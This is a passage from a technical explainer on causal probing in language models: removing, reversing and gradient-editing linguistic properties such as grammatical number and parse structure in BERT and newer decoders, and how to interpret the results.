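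Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend starting with mean projection, which needs less computation, and adding LEACE if the controls raise doubts. Many researchers still use INLP. The same team counted 59 papers since 2024 that cited *Amnesic Probing* without mentioning either alternative.

The choice of method can also change which layer seems to matter most. Belrose and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from one BERT layer at a time. The largest effect was at layer 6 with INLP, which reduced the rank of the embeddings by 360, and at layer 11 with LEACE, which reduced it by 17. Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest effect at layer 11, after subtracting the effect of removing random directions.

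Because LEACE does so little other damage, Belrose and colleagues could apply it at every layer in turn, in decoders with up to 30 billion parameters. They measured each model's error in bits per byte, where lower is better. Removing part-of-speech information raised the error of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA from 0.69 to 1.73, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An older method that ignores correlations between coordinates raised the error to 3.24, so using it would have greatly exaggerated the importance of parts of speech.

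### Where BERT uses grammatical number

Removal is more informative when the task requires the property. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) used INLP to remove grammatical number from BERT's embeddings and tested whether the model still chose the right verb form in sentences from Wikipedia. They removed it either at the subject or at the blank where the verb belonged. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy BERT lost.

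| Layer | 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number removed at the subject | 32 | 29 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Number removed at the blank | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 29 | 33 | 23 |

In these layers, removing the same number of random directions lowered the score by at most one point. INLP passes the control easily here because it removed at most 70 directions from any one layer.

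BERT uses the subject's number from the subject's embedding in the early layers and from the blank's embedding in the late layers, so the information must move between them. By about layer 7, a probe can read number from the blank's embedding almost perfectly, but deleting it there has no effect, presumably because later layers can copy it again from other words. An experimenter who tested only the blank at layer 7 would wrongly conclude that BERT doesn't use number.

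Lasri and colleagues also tested how the information gets from the subject to the blank. Accuracy fell by only about 10 points when they stopped the blank from attending directly to the subject across several layers, but by up to 40 points when they stopped every word from attending to the subject. Much of the information therefore reaches the blank through other words.

BERT also represents number differently at the two positions. Lasri and colleagues found little effect when they removed from the blank the directions learned from nouns, or from the subject the directions learned from verbs. A probe trained on the wrong kind of word can therefore produce a null result even at the right layer and position.

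### What removal can and cannot answer

When removing a property does clearly more harm than removing random directions, the model probably uses that property or something closely correlated with it. If removal does no harm, the result is harder to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists among the assumptions of amnesic probing that a procedure exists to remove the property "surgically". But a linear method may leave behind information that the model can still use, and later layers may restore what was deleted earlier. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on the later layers recovered all but 6 to 13 points of their accuracy.

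Removing a property may set it to a default value instead of leaving it blank. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) studied three decoders with up to 8 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an embedding into a short list of features. When they removed the "plural" features from a plural subject, the model produced singular verbs. The corresponding "singular" features had less influence, which suggests that these models mark the plural and treat its absence as singular. For such a model, removing number from "boys" amounts to making it singular. Accuracy would fall for plural subjects and stay the same for singular ones, and an average over both wouldn't show this difference.

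Even a perfect removal can't show how a property's value affects the output. Testing the model on the embedding (0, −2) shows that it needs the first coordinate to choose a verb, but not that a negative value would make it choose "lock", because the experimenter never tries one. A model that merely became unreliable without information about grammatical number would lose accuracy in the same way as one that follows the rules of agreement. Testing whether the model follows those rules requires an embedding with the opposite value, such as (−3, −2), and the directions that INLP finds can also be used to construct one.

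## Reversing a property with linear classifiers

If singular and plural subjects are equally common, a model that has lost grammatical number can still guess the right verb about half the time. If the experimenter reverses the number instead, a model that relies on it should choose the wrong verb almost every time. Reversal is therefore a stricter test than removal, because general damage would rarely cause such consistent errors.

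Ravfogel and colleagues designed AlterRep to make such reversals with the directions that INLP finds.

### The equations

Suppose that INLP has trained m classifiers for a property with two values, and that their weight vectors w₁ to wₘ each have length one. The component of an embedding x along wᵢ is wᵢ·x. If it is positive, classifier i reports one value, and if it is negative, the other. Any embedding can be split into a part inside the property's subspace and a part outside it:

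x = n + Σᵢ (wᵢ·x) wᵢ

The sum is the inside part, and n is the rest. AlterRep gives every component in the sum the sign of the wanted value, multiplies them all by a positive number α, and adds n back unchanged. The two possible results are

x⁺ = n + α Σᵢ |wᵢ·x| wᵢ  
x⁻ = n − α Σᵢ |wᵢ·x| wᵢ

Ravfogel and colleagues write the signs as powers of −1, which gives the same vectors. The first embedding encodes the positive value and the second encodes the negative value, regardless of which value x originally encoded.

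Every classifier then reports the wanted value. Applying classifier j to x⁺ gives

wⱼ·x⁺ = wⱼ·n + α Σᵢ |wᵢ·x| (wⱼ·wᵢ) = α |wⱼ·x|

The term wⱼ·n is zero because n has no component along wⱼ. INLP removes the earlier directions from the embeddings before it trains each new classifier, so the directions are perpendicular and wⱼ·wᵢ is zero unless i = j. This leaves α |wⱼ·x|, which is positive, and the same steps for x⁻ give −α |wⱼ·x|, which is negative. The proof assumes that wⱼ·x is not exactly zero and that each classifier's threshold is zero. It also covers only the classifiers used to make the edit. A new probe or the model itself might still find the old value elsewhere in the embedding.

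In the two-coordinate example, a single classifier for the subject's number, with w = (1, 0), is enough to edit the original embedding (3, −2).

| α | Edited towards plural | Edited towards singular |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (removal) | (0, −2) | (0, −2) |
| 0.1 | (−0.3, −2) | (0.3, −2) |
| 1 | (−3, −2) | (3, −2) |
| 4 | (−12, −2) | (12, −2) |

With one direction and α = 1, editing a singular embedding towards plural gives its mirror image, and editing it towards singular changes nothing. With several directions, an edit can change an embedding that already has the wanted value. For example, in (3, −1, −2), the first two coordinates hold the subject's number but have opposite signs, and the last is again the nearest noun's number. An edit towards singular with α = 1 gives (3, 1, −2), where both of the subject's coordinates indicate singular. AlterRep can therefore strengthen a correct but weakly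 encoded value as well as reverse it.

### How strong an edit, and in how many directions

The invented model's prediction depends only on the sign of the first coordinate, so it predicts "lock" for both −0.3 and −12. In a real model, the size also matters, because later layers combine the edited components with many others, which could outweigh a component of −0.3. An experimenter who saw no change in the output might then wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use number. A large α makes the edit harder to outweigh, but it can also produce an embedding unlike any the model computes by itself.

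The experimenter also has to choose how many directions to edit. Each round of INLP finds a direction less closely associated with the property than the one before. If the experimenter stops too early, the model may still be able to recover the old value from the unedited directions. After too many rounds, the edit starts to change unrelated information.

Ravfogel and colleagues used eight directions and α = 4. Other settings gave similar trends, with two exceptions. Setting α to 8, and to a lesser degree 6, also raised the probability of error in control sentences, though much less than in sentences with attractors. With 32 or 64 directions, editing before BERT's first layer also affected the control sentences.

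Srinivasan, Govindarajan and Mahowald (2023), in *Counterfactually Probing Language Identity in Multilingual Models*, applied AlterRep to the language of a word in mBERT and XLM-R, two masked models trained on about 100 languages each. In XLM-R, INLP needed around 32 rounds before its classifiers could no longer tell two languages apart, and by then the model's predictions were gibberish. The researchers therefore used four rounds for ordinary sentences, which left some information about language in the embedding but kept the model working.

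### Relative clauses in BERT

In sentences such as "The skater that the officers love [MASK] happy", Ravfogel and colleagues edited only the embedding at the blank, in one layer at a time.

In the smaller BERT, encoding "inside the clause" raised the probability of error, as predicted. The largest rise was 14 percentage points, in layer 7. The probability of error was 8% before the edit and averaged about 22% after it, so BERT still usually favoured the right verb.

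Encoding "outside the clause" lowered the probability of error by at most 2 points, in layer 6, and the error bars before and after the edit overlapped. On sentences where BERT had preferred the wrong verb, the same edit lowered the probability of error by up to 16 points and switched the preference to the right verb in up to 30% of cases. Unrelated disturbances might also correct some of these mistakes.

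The edits had the predicted effects only in layers 5 to 8. Yet a linear probe could tell with over 90% accuracy whether a word was inside a relative clause, in all 12 layers and for every type of relative clause. The probe results alone would have given no reason to single out the middle layers.

The timing is consistent with Lasri and colleagues' finding that removing grammatical number from the blank did harm only from layer 9 onwards. One possible explanation is that BERT uses the clause boundary in the middle layers to work out which noun's number the blank needs, and afterwards uses only the number. The boundary would then remain readable in the last layers without affecting the verb. An edit at the blank in the first layers might fail because later layers can work out the boundary again from the other words.

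*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) found a gap between probe results and model behavior in more recent models too. Across 32 openly available models, the syntactic features that probes extracted did not predict how well the models did on tests of English syntax. The study didn't edit the models' embeddings, so it supports the general distinction between encoding a property and using it but doesn't show which layers use the property.

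### Does the edit affect only relative clauses?

Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on the others, but with smaller effects. For example, an experimenter can learn the directions from clauses like "that was welcomed by the employee" and use them to edit the blank after "that the officers love". Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that BERT represents clause boundaries partly in a form shared by all five types and partly in forms specific to each.

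The effect did not extend to every kind of embedded clause. In "The bankers knew the officer [MASK] nice", the blank is inside a clause that depends on "knew" and is not a relative clause. The edits had no significant effect on these sentences, though they should have changed the verb if BERT marked the boundaries of all embedded clauses in the same way. They also had no significant effect on relative-clause sentences without an attractor.

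Ravfogel and colleagues also repeated the procedure ten times, each time replacing the eight learned directions with a different random set. In the smaller BERT, the probability of error sometimes changed very slightly, but not in the pattern they had predicted for relative clauses. Editing eight arbitrary directions is therefore not enough to produce the main result.

The random-subspace control matches the number of directions but not the size of the edit. AlterRep multiplies the embedding's existing component along each direction, so using a random subspace may move the embedding much more or much less than using the learned one. A fairer comparison would also match the distance moved.

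They then tested the larger BERT and four smaller versions. The last column lists the layers where encoding "inside" raised the probability of error more than edits in random subspaces did.

| Model | Layers | Numbers per embedding | Layers with the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 24 | 1,024 | 12–17 |
| BERT-base (the smaller BERT above) | 12 | 768 | 5–8 |
| BERT-medium | 8 | 512 | 4, 5 |
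| BERT-small | 4 | 512 | 2 |
| BERT-mini | 4 | 256 | 3 |
| BERT-tiny | 2 | 128 | none |

In the four smallest models, random edits changed the probability of error more than in BERT-base. This may be partly because eight directions are 1% of the dimensions of a BERT-base embedding but 6% of those of a BERT-tiny one. Without the random control, an experimenter might have mistaken some of this change for evidence that the small models use clause boundaries.

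### When the edit has little effect

Like linear removal, AlterRep is limited because BERT's non-linear layers may use information that the edit did not change. These layers may also transform the edited embedding in ways that the classifiers don't capture. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore advise caution about concluding anything from a null result, but if the output changes as predicted, they conclude that the property affects the model's behaviour.

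The relative-clause effect was modest, which raises the question of whether linear directions carry most of what the model uses or only a small part. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, obtained a much larger effect with the same collection of sentences. They edited the subject's grammatical number instead of the clause boundary, again with eight directions from INLP. Their formula multiplies every component in the subspace by the same negative factor, −4 in the main experiment. For one direction, this is the same as AlterRep with α = 4. When components have different signs, the formula reverses each of them, so their signs still differ, whereas AlterRep gives them all the same sign.

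Before the edit, BERT gave the right verb a higher probability than the wrong one in 91.7% of sentences. After Hao and Linzen edited the embeddings of all the words at layer 8, the wrong verb had the higher probability in 84.6%. The 84.6% is for the most effective combination of edit strength and number of directions they tried, but the other combinations gave the same general pattern. They found similar results in 25 other BERT models that differed in their random starting weights.

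Hao and Linzen suggest that earlier work, including the relative-clause study, found smaller effects because linear directions formed only a small part of how those models represented the properties. Another possible reason is that Ravfogel and colleagues edited only the blank, since Hao and Linzen's results depended heavily on which words they edited. When they edited only the subject at layer 8, BERT was still right in 57.5% of sentences.

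The other words matter because they can also show whether the subject is singular or plural. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" shows that the subject is singular. For sentences like this, editing the subject alone in any layer up to the sixth reduced accuracy almost to zero. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" also shows that the subject is singular. For these sentences, editing the subject had no effect, either alone or together with "admires". By the middle layers, BERT had apparently copied the subject's number to additional positions.

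In layers 10 to 12, even editing every word had no effect when Hao and Linzen used directions learned from embeddings of subjects. When they instead learned the directions from the position of the main verb and edited the blank at layer 12, accuracy fell to 7.6%. The first edits had failed because they used the wrong directions. Hao and Linzen note that a failed edit can never prove that BERT doesn't use a linear encoding, since INLP might have missed it.

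Hao and Linzen also checked for side effects on words that have no grammatical number in English, such as prepositions. Editing these words in the number subspace left BERT's perplexity on them (a measure of how badly it predicts them) unchanged. Editing them in a random eight-dimensional subspace multiplied the perplexity by 52.8 on average. Random subspaces barely changed the error scores in the relative-clause study, but the two results need not conflict, because the error score covers only the words "is" and "are".

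### Other properties and newer models

Srinivasan and colleagues applied AlterRep to the last layer of mBERT and XLM-R to test whether the models use information about which language a word belongs to. Given "I ate a [MASK]", an edit towards Spanish should make "cereza" (cherry) more probable and "cherry" less so. In mBERT, the translation of the original word became more probable in 98% of cases across four language pairs, but so did a random word from the target language, such as "lápiz" (pencil), also in 98% of cases. The edits made words in the target language more probable in general, with no clear advantage for the translation.

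They also edited the embeddings of sentences towards the language the sentences were already in. The original word became more probable in 54% of cases in mBERT and only 36% in XLM-R. As with the "outside" edit in relative clauses, there was little room for improvement, and a large edit towards a value that is already correct can make predictions worse.

Researchers still use AlterRep as a baseline, and it had the highest overall reliability score when Canby and colleagues tested several methods. In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) applied it to the last layer of two decoders, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M, using 32 directions and an α of 0.1 or 0.5. These values shrink the components to a tenth or half of their original size, so the edited embedding encodes the new value more weakly than a mirror image (α = 1) would.

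For subject number in sentences from Wikipedia, a separately trained probe gave the new value an average probability of 0.95 in Llama and over 0.99 in Pythia. On some other grammatical tasks, the average for Pythia was only about 0.5. Khorasani and colleagues assessed the edits only with probes and did not measure whether the models' predictions changed. Their results show that AlterRep can change a probe's output on a modern decoder's embeddings, but they don't show whether the decoder uses the information the probe detects.

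A closely related edit did change the output of recent models. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) examines the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on the sound at the start of the following word. A decoder chooses the article before producing that word, so it has to predict the sound. The experiment replaced the embedding's component along one direction, associated with this sound, with the average component for one of the two classes. At its most effective, the edit switched the model's top prediction between the two articles in roughly 84–90% of test cases, in all three models. Using an average also avoids having to choose α, since the new component has a size typical of real embeddings.

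All of these edits set a property to one of two values. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that a variant of AlterRep could handle nested relative clauses, using labels for how deeply each word is nested. A full parse is harder to edit this way because a structural probe predicts the distance between every pair of words in a sentence, so there is no single sign to reverse.

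## Searching for a counterfactual embedding by gradient descent

A structural probe has no sign to reverse, so Tucker and colleagues search for the altered embedding in many small steps. Their method works with any probe that has a gradient, meaning that one can calculate how a tiny change in each coordinate of the embedding would change the probe's output. Both linear and nonlinear neural-network probes have gradients.

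1. Train a probe f to predict the property from the embeddings at layer k, then freeze its weights.
2. Run the sentence through the lower part of the model and copy the resulting embedding z. The copy, z′, is the starting point.
3. Choose the value p′ that z′ should encode, such as the other parse of the sentence. A loss L measures how far the probe's output for z′ is from p′.
4. Move z′ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

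   z′ ← z′ − η ∇L(f(z′), p′)

Here η is the step size, and the gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss rises with each coordinate of z′.
5. Repeat step 4 until a stopping rule applies, then run the upper part of the model on z′.

Training a probe involves much the same calculation, except that it changes the probe's weights and keeps the embeddings fixed. The search uses neither the upper part of the model nor the model's predicted words, so it doesn't directly optimize for a different output.

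### The two-coordinate example

Suppose a logistic probe for the earlier embedding (3, −2) reads only the subject's number, x₁, and gives "singular" the probability 1 / (1 + e^(−x₁)). The target is "plural", and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gives to "plural". The gradient of this loss with respect to x₁ is the probability of "singular", so with a step size of 1, each step subtracts that probability from x₁.

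| Step | x₁ | Probe's probability of "singular" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 2.05 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 1.16 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 4 | −0.20 | 0.45 |

The embedding crosses the boundary after four steps, and the invented model switches from "locks" to "lock". The second coordinate stays at −2 because the probe doesn't use it. The steps get smaller as the probe's probability for "plural" rises, so the search takes 25 steps to pass −3, which AlterRep reaches in a single calculation.

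A probe that wrongly adds the two coordinates gives a different result. One step turns (3, −2) into (2.27, −2.73). The sum is now negative, so the probe's output is "plural", but the model still predicts "locks". If the search continues, the first coordinate eventually becomes negative too, and the verb changes. The faulty probe can therefore produce a null or a positive result, depending on when the search stops.

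### Changing a parse tree

For the linear distance probe, the gradient of the predicted distance ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² with respect to hᵢ is 2BᵀB(hᵢ − hⱼ). A step of gradient descent moves the two embeddings within the row space of B, closer together if the predicted distance is larger than the distance in the target tree and farther apart if it is smaller.

In "The woman saw the boy and the dog [MASK] falling", the words "boy" and "dog" are one step apart when they form a single phrase. When "dog" begins a new clause, they are three steps apart under the usual conventions for dependency trees. Editing towards the first reading therefore moves their embeddings closer together, while the rest of the loss moves every other pair of words towards its own target distance. The search adjusts all the embeddings in the sentence at once, not just the one at the blank.

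Tucker and colleagues ran the search with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, at a learning rate of 0.0001. Adam divides each coordinate's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a coordinate typically moves by no more than about 0.0001 per update. Because of this scaling, the edit can leave the subspace defined by B, whereas plain gradient descent on a linear probe would keep it inside.

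They stopped the search after 5,000 updates in a row failed to lower the loss. This limit, called patience, needs no adjustment for each task, unlike the alternatives of a loss threshold or a maximum number of updates. Patience values from 50 to 5,000 gave similar results in brief trials. Producing one altered embedding took less than a minute on a desktop graphics card, or less than a second on average in batches of 80.

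Patience works for a distance probe because the probe's loss reaches a minimum when the predicted distances match the tree. It would not work for the logistic probe above, whose loss keeps falling as x₁ becomes more negative. In their 2022 follow-up, Tucker and colleagues instead stopped at chosen loss values, and found that lower values, which take more steps to reach, typically had larger effects on the output. The size of an effect therefore depends partly on the stopping rule.

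### Results for two BERT models

The 2021 experiment used two BERT models, one trained to fill in masked words and another further trained to answer questions. For each model, Tucker and colleagues trained four kinds of probe at each of 25 layers, counting the initial embeddings as a layer. Two were Hewitt and Manning's linear depth and distance probes. The other two were non-linear networks, with two and three layers, that predicted distance. They trained the probes on 5,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed English text. All four kinds recovered syntax well from both models, and the non-linear distance probes outperformed the linear one.

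They tested the masked-word model on the Coordination and NP/Z sentences described earlier, where the parse determines whether a plural verb or an adverb fits the blank. Edits based on the three-layer distance probe shifted its predictions towards the words that fit the imposed parse. The table lists the layers where the differences were significant at the 1% level.

| Suite and measure | Higher than with the original embedding | Higher than with the other parse |
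|---|---|---|
| Coordination: share of plural words after the plural edit | layers 6–14, among others | layers 4–21 |
| NP/Z: share of adverbs after the adverb edit | layers 4–13 | layers 5–19 |

In one NP/Z sentence, the model originally predicted "it" or "they". Editing the layer 5 embedding towards the adverb parse made words such as "suddenly" more probable. The effect also held across long runs of neighbouring layers, which would be unlikely if the positive results among the 25 tests were due to chance.

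Tucker and colleagues also drew the dependency trees of the altered embeddings and found that they matched the intended parses. This is weak evidence that the edit worked, because the trees appear to come from the same probe that guided it, and the search succeeds exactly when that probe produces the intended tree.

The question-answering model showed no comparable effect. In the relative clause and NP/VP suites, its answers depended more on the layer where Tucker and colleagues inserted the altered embedding than on the choice of parse, and none of the four probes produced a consistent effect. They suggested that this model may not use the syntax its embeddings encode, but acknowledged that the experiment could not prove it. They cited earlier evidence that training on a specific task makes a model's representations less like those of humans. In a follow-up with better probes, however, they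 found that a question-answering BERT does use syntax.

### Distance and depth probes

In the masked-word model, edits based on depth probes had no consistent effect, although the probes were accurate. Tucker and colleagues concluded that the model seems to use a representation of syntax based on distances in the parse tree.

Another explanation is that the search has much less to change when it targets depths rather than distances. In "When the dog scratched the vet [MASK] ran", the noun "vet" is two steps below the root if it is the object of "scratched", and one step below if it is the subject of "ran". Only "vet" and its article change depth, each by one step, but their distances to all the other words change. A depth probe also doesn't specify which word each word is attached to, so an embedding can match all the target depths without encoding the target tree.

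The later experiments make it less likely that the model uses distance but not depth. In 2022, Tucker and colleagues changed how they trained the depth probes, and edits based on the new probes did shift the masked-word model's predictions, so the original null result was at least partly due to the probes.

### Should probes be simple?

In the 2021 experiment, the non-linear distance probes changed the masked-word model's predictions more effectively than the linear one. Tucker and colleagues therefore wrote that the common advice to prefer simple probes may be misleading. However, a non-linear probe may also lead to larger edits, which may have larger effects for reasons unrelated to syntax. Comparing edits of equal size would separate these explanations.

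*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) provides a clearer case of a non-linear probe finding what a linear one missed. Li and colleagues trained a small GPT model on move sequences from the board game Othello and probed it for whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer. A two-layer probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time at its best layer, compared with about 26% on a network with random weights. Li and colleagues then used the same kind of search as Tucker and colleagues to change the colour of a disc in the model's embeddings, and the legal moves the model predicted changed accordingly. They had to repeat the edit at each later layer because those layers also received information about the board from unedited embeddings.

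*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the same kind of model linearly encodes a closely related description of the board, and that simple vector arithmetic is enough to control its moves. The linear probes had failed with one way of labelling the squares, but a linear representation could be found with another, so their failure did not settle the matter in favour of flexible probes.

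The most flexible probe does not always give the best edits. In *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022) applied the method to the decoders GPT-2 and GPT-2 XL, using NP/Z openings such as "Even though the band left the party". Because decoders read from left to right, the probes predicted the steps of a parser that does the same. The parser keeps a stack of partial trees and repeatedly decides whether to join the top two or move on to the next word.

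Eisape and colleagues compared three probes. The first calculated the parser's decisions from linear distances and depths, the second applied a small non-linear network to the top two words on the stack, and the third had no stack and used attention over all the earlier words. Only edits based on the second probe shifted the model's predictions as expected. Yet the third probe, which made the fewest assumptions, predicted the parser's individual decisions most accurately. Accuracy and simplicity are therefore both poor criteria for choosing a probe, and it is better to try several and compare how edits based on each change the model's output.

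### Are these edits adversarial examples?

The search for z′ uses the same mathematics as adversarial attacks on image classifiers, with the probe in place of the classifier. It may therefore find an embedding that changes the probe's output without encoding a different parse.

Having many coordinates makes this easy. For example, a linear probe might have 768 weights, each either 0.05 or −0.05, and a weighted sum of 3 for some embedding. Shifting every coordinate by only 0.1 in the direction that lowers the sum reduces it by 768 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.84, to −0.84. The probe's prediction flips, although no single coordinate has changed much.

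Tucker and colleagues gave three replies:

- They look for embeddings that change the model's output as well as the probe's.
- Their sentences are ambiguous, so the search moves the embedding towards another valid parse and not towards an error.
- A change that affects only the probe is still informative, because it shows that the probe and the model rely on different features.

The first reply is persuasive for the masked-word model. If an edit merely exploited a quirk of the probe, there would be no particular reason for it to make "were" more probable under one parse and less probable under the other. The probe learned from parse trees, and the search did not use the model's predictions, so the agreement between the imposed parse and the model's output is evidence that the probe and the model share features.

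However, those features may not be the parse itself. Adversarial images made for one classifier often fool others, because the classifiers have learned some of the same cues. An embedding edited towards "the boy and the dog" as one phrase might also contain a stronger signal that the next verb is plural, and that signal alone could change the prediction. Using ambiguous sentences doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees only that the target parse is valid for the sentence, not that z′ is an embedding the model would produce if it had adopted that parse.

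Comparing the two parses cancels out damage that affects both edits equally. The NP/Z results show signs of such damage. At layers 14 to 19, the adverb edit gave adverbs a larger share than the noun edit did, but the table of significant layers shows no increase over the original embedding. Any edit at these layers may have lowered the share of adverbs, with the parse determining only by how much.

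The GPT-2 experiment included a more direct check. As well as continuations that fit one parse, Eisape and colleagues tested continuations that fitted both parses or neither, which should not have depended on the parse they imposed. The edits did not have the predicted effects on these. The main effects were also small in absolute terms, although at the most responsive layer the continuation that fitted the imposed parse became about eight times as likely. (Eisape and colleagues also give this increase as 3 nats, which would be a factor of 20, so the unit was probably bits.)

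The third reply is true, but it weakens the conclusion about the question-answering model. If an edit changes features that the probe uses but the model doesn't, the output will stay the same even if the model relies heavily on syntax. The null result shows only that this probe and this model did not share the relevant features, not that the model ignores the parse.

Taking the gradient from the model's own output avoids relying on a probe's features. Khorasani and colleagues do this by raising the score of a target word, such as "are", and lowering that of the original word, such as "is". At the last layer, the edit moves the embedding along the difference between the two words' output weights. This controls the prediction efficiently, but the edit is no longer independent of the model's output, as it was in the informative masked-word result. It would change "is" to "are" even in a model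 that didn't use the subject's number, so the change in the verb isn't evidence that the model uses it.

### Lexical relations

In *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023) also applied gradient-based edits to meaning, covering 14 relations between words or concepts, such as being a type of something, part of it or made of it. They used the smaller BERT and RoBERTa, a similar masked model. A typical prompt is "cats are a type of [MASK] that purrs".

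For each relation, they trained a non-linear probe to predict whether a candidate word was the right answer from the last-layer embeddings of the blank and the candidate. A linear probe would not be enough, because it scores each embedding separately and adds the two scores. Suppose "cat" goes with "animal" and "car" with "vehicle". The scores of the two correct pairs then add up to the same total as those of the two incorrect pairs, "cat" with "vehicle" and "car" with "animal", so no threshold can put both correct pairs above it and both incorrect pairs below it.

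Davies and colleagues describe the search of Tucker and colleagues as an attack without limits, which continues until the loss stops falling however far the embedding has moved. To reduce damage to other information, they allowed no coordinate to change by more than a fixed amount, ε. Their main experiments used a single step:

h′ = h − ε · sign(∇L(g(h), y′))

where g is the probe and y′ is the target label. (Their formula has a plus sign, which would raise the loss, but they describe the step as lowering it.) Every coordinate with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly ε. They also tried a version with 40 smaller steps that stays within the same limit.

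They set ε to 0.1. At 0.3, even random changes did considerable damage, while at smaller values only a few test predictions changed. A higher limit allows a more thorough change in the target property but also more damage to other properties. Canby and colleagues later combined these two effects into a single reliability score. Editing the blank in the last layer also helps because no later layer can restore the original information from other words.

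If a model answers "type of" prompts by using that relation, disrupting it should change the answers, and disrupting the other 13 relations should not. Davies and colleagues combined these expectations in a competence score. For the relation that the prompt asks about, they measured the share of the model's top predictions that changed, and for each of the others, the share that stayed the same. The score is the average over all 14 edits.

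BERT scored 0.381 and RoBERTa 0.334, while a model whose predictions always changed completely would score 1/14, or about 0.07. Davies and colleagues concluded that both models are partly competent, because they use the right relation but also rely on irrelevant associations. They suggested this could explain why such models do well with some wordings of a question and badly with others.

The average score does not establish this, because 13 of its 14 parts are higher when predictions stay the same. A model that no edit affected would score 13/14, or 0.93, without using any of the relations. If every edit instead left a share q of the top predictions unchanged, whichever relation it targeted, the score would be (1 + 12q)/14, which equals BERT's average of 0.381 when q is about 0.36. A model that does not distinguish the relevant relation from the others could therefore get the same average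 as BERT. Reporting the change for the relevant relation separately from the other 13 would show whether BERT distinguishes them.

Differences between the two models provide some further evidence. RoBERTa tended to do better relative to BERT on tasks where its competence score was also higher relative to BERT's (rank correlation 0.508), but with only 14 tasks, the correlation is not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.064).

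## Why a test can miss a property that the model uses

In 2021, Tucker and colleagues found that changing the parse encoded in a question-answering BERT's embeddings had no consistent effect on its answers. They re-examined this null result in 2022 because they suspected it was false. The model might use syntax, but the probe that guided the edits might have learned to read a different copy of the syntactic information from the one the model uses.

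Suppose the invented embedding has a third coordinate that repeats the subject's number, giving (3, −2, 3), but the model still uses only the first coordinate. Since the first and third coordinates always agree, a probe can predict the subject's number perfectly from either one, and nothing in its training shows which one the model uses.

| Coordinates the probe uses | Embedding after reversal | Output |
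|---|---|---|
| Third only | (3, −2, −3) | locks |
| First and third | (−3, −2, −3) | lock |

An experimenter whose probe uses only the third coordinate would wrongly conclude that the model ignores the subject's number. INLP is less prone to this error than a gradient search, which stops when its one probe gives the desired answer, because INLP's next classifier would find the first coordinate.

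Solinsky and Pakhomov found that only some of the features that mark plural nouns in Pythia-70M affect the verb, so a probe could identify plurals accurately from features that play no part in agreement. The features that do affect the verb partly duplicate each other. In one set of sentences with relative clauses, the study found eight such features in the input word vectors. Giving a plural subject the singular value of one of them moved the model's verb preference 20% to 64% of the way to the singular. One feature is strongest on nouns for people and another on nouns for objects, so they are not exact copies. In the same sentences, Gemma-2-2B had three such features and Llama-3.1-8B had two.

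### How much the halves of an embedding overlap

Tucker and colleagues looked for redundancy in BERT by splitting each embedding from layer 4 into its first 384 and last 384 numbers. They estimated the mutual information between each half and a word's depth in the parse tree, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The estimates below are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

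| Model | First half | Second half | Whole embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked words | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Question answering | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Inference | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

The whole embedding of the masked-word model contains an estimated 2.7 nats, barely more than the 2.6 in the second half alone. If the two halves contained separate information, the total would be at least 2.2 + 2.6 = 4.8 nats.

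These figures come from a neural network trained to maximize a lower bound on the mutual information, so the true values may be higher. An underestimate for the whole embedding could make the halves look redundant when they aren't. But 4.8 nats would be enough to distinguish about 120 equally likely depths, far more than ordinary parse trees have. So if the estimates for the halves are sound, the halves must contain some of the same information.

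This overlap doesn't prove that BERT stores separate copies of the parse. If a property shifted all 768 coordinates slightly, a probe could detect it in either half, even though there would be only one direction to edit. A probe might also infer depth indirectly, from the words and word order encoded in a half. The estimates don't show which coordinates the later layers use. They make a mismatch between the probe and the model plausible, but only an intervention can show whether that mismatch caused the null result.

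### Dropout probes

To make a probe use every copy, Tucker and colleagues added a dropout layer in front of it. For each batch of training examples, this layer sets randomly chosen coordinates of the embedding to zero, and the probe has to predict the parse from the rest. In the example, a probe that uses only the third coordinate fails whenever that coordinate is zeroed, so it learns to use the first one too. Dropout is off during the gradient search, which can change every coordinate the probe has learned to use.

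If the probe uses every coordinate that carries the parse, then it also uses any of those coordinates that the model uses. If the model relies on the parse, an edit that changes all of them should therefore change the model's output.

In practice, the probe also has to weight the copies fairly evenly. Suppose a linear probe computes 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₃. Plain gradient descent moves each coordinate in proportion to its weight, so when the probe's score reaches zero, the embedding is about (2.6, −2, −0.3) and the model still predicts "locks". The first coordinate doesn't become negative until the third has passed −24. (Adam's scaled steps reduce this imbalance.)

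Dropout may also be less effective when each copy of the property occupies many coordinates. If one copy is spread over hundreds of coordinates, the probe can still read much of it after 40% are masked, so training does less to make the probe learn another copy.

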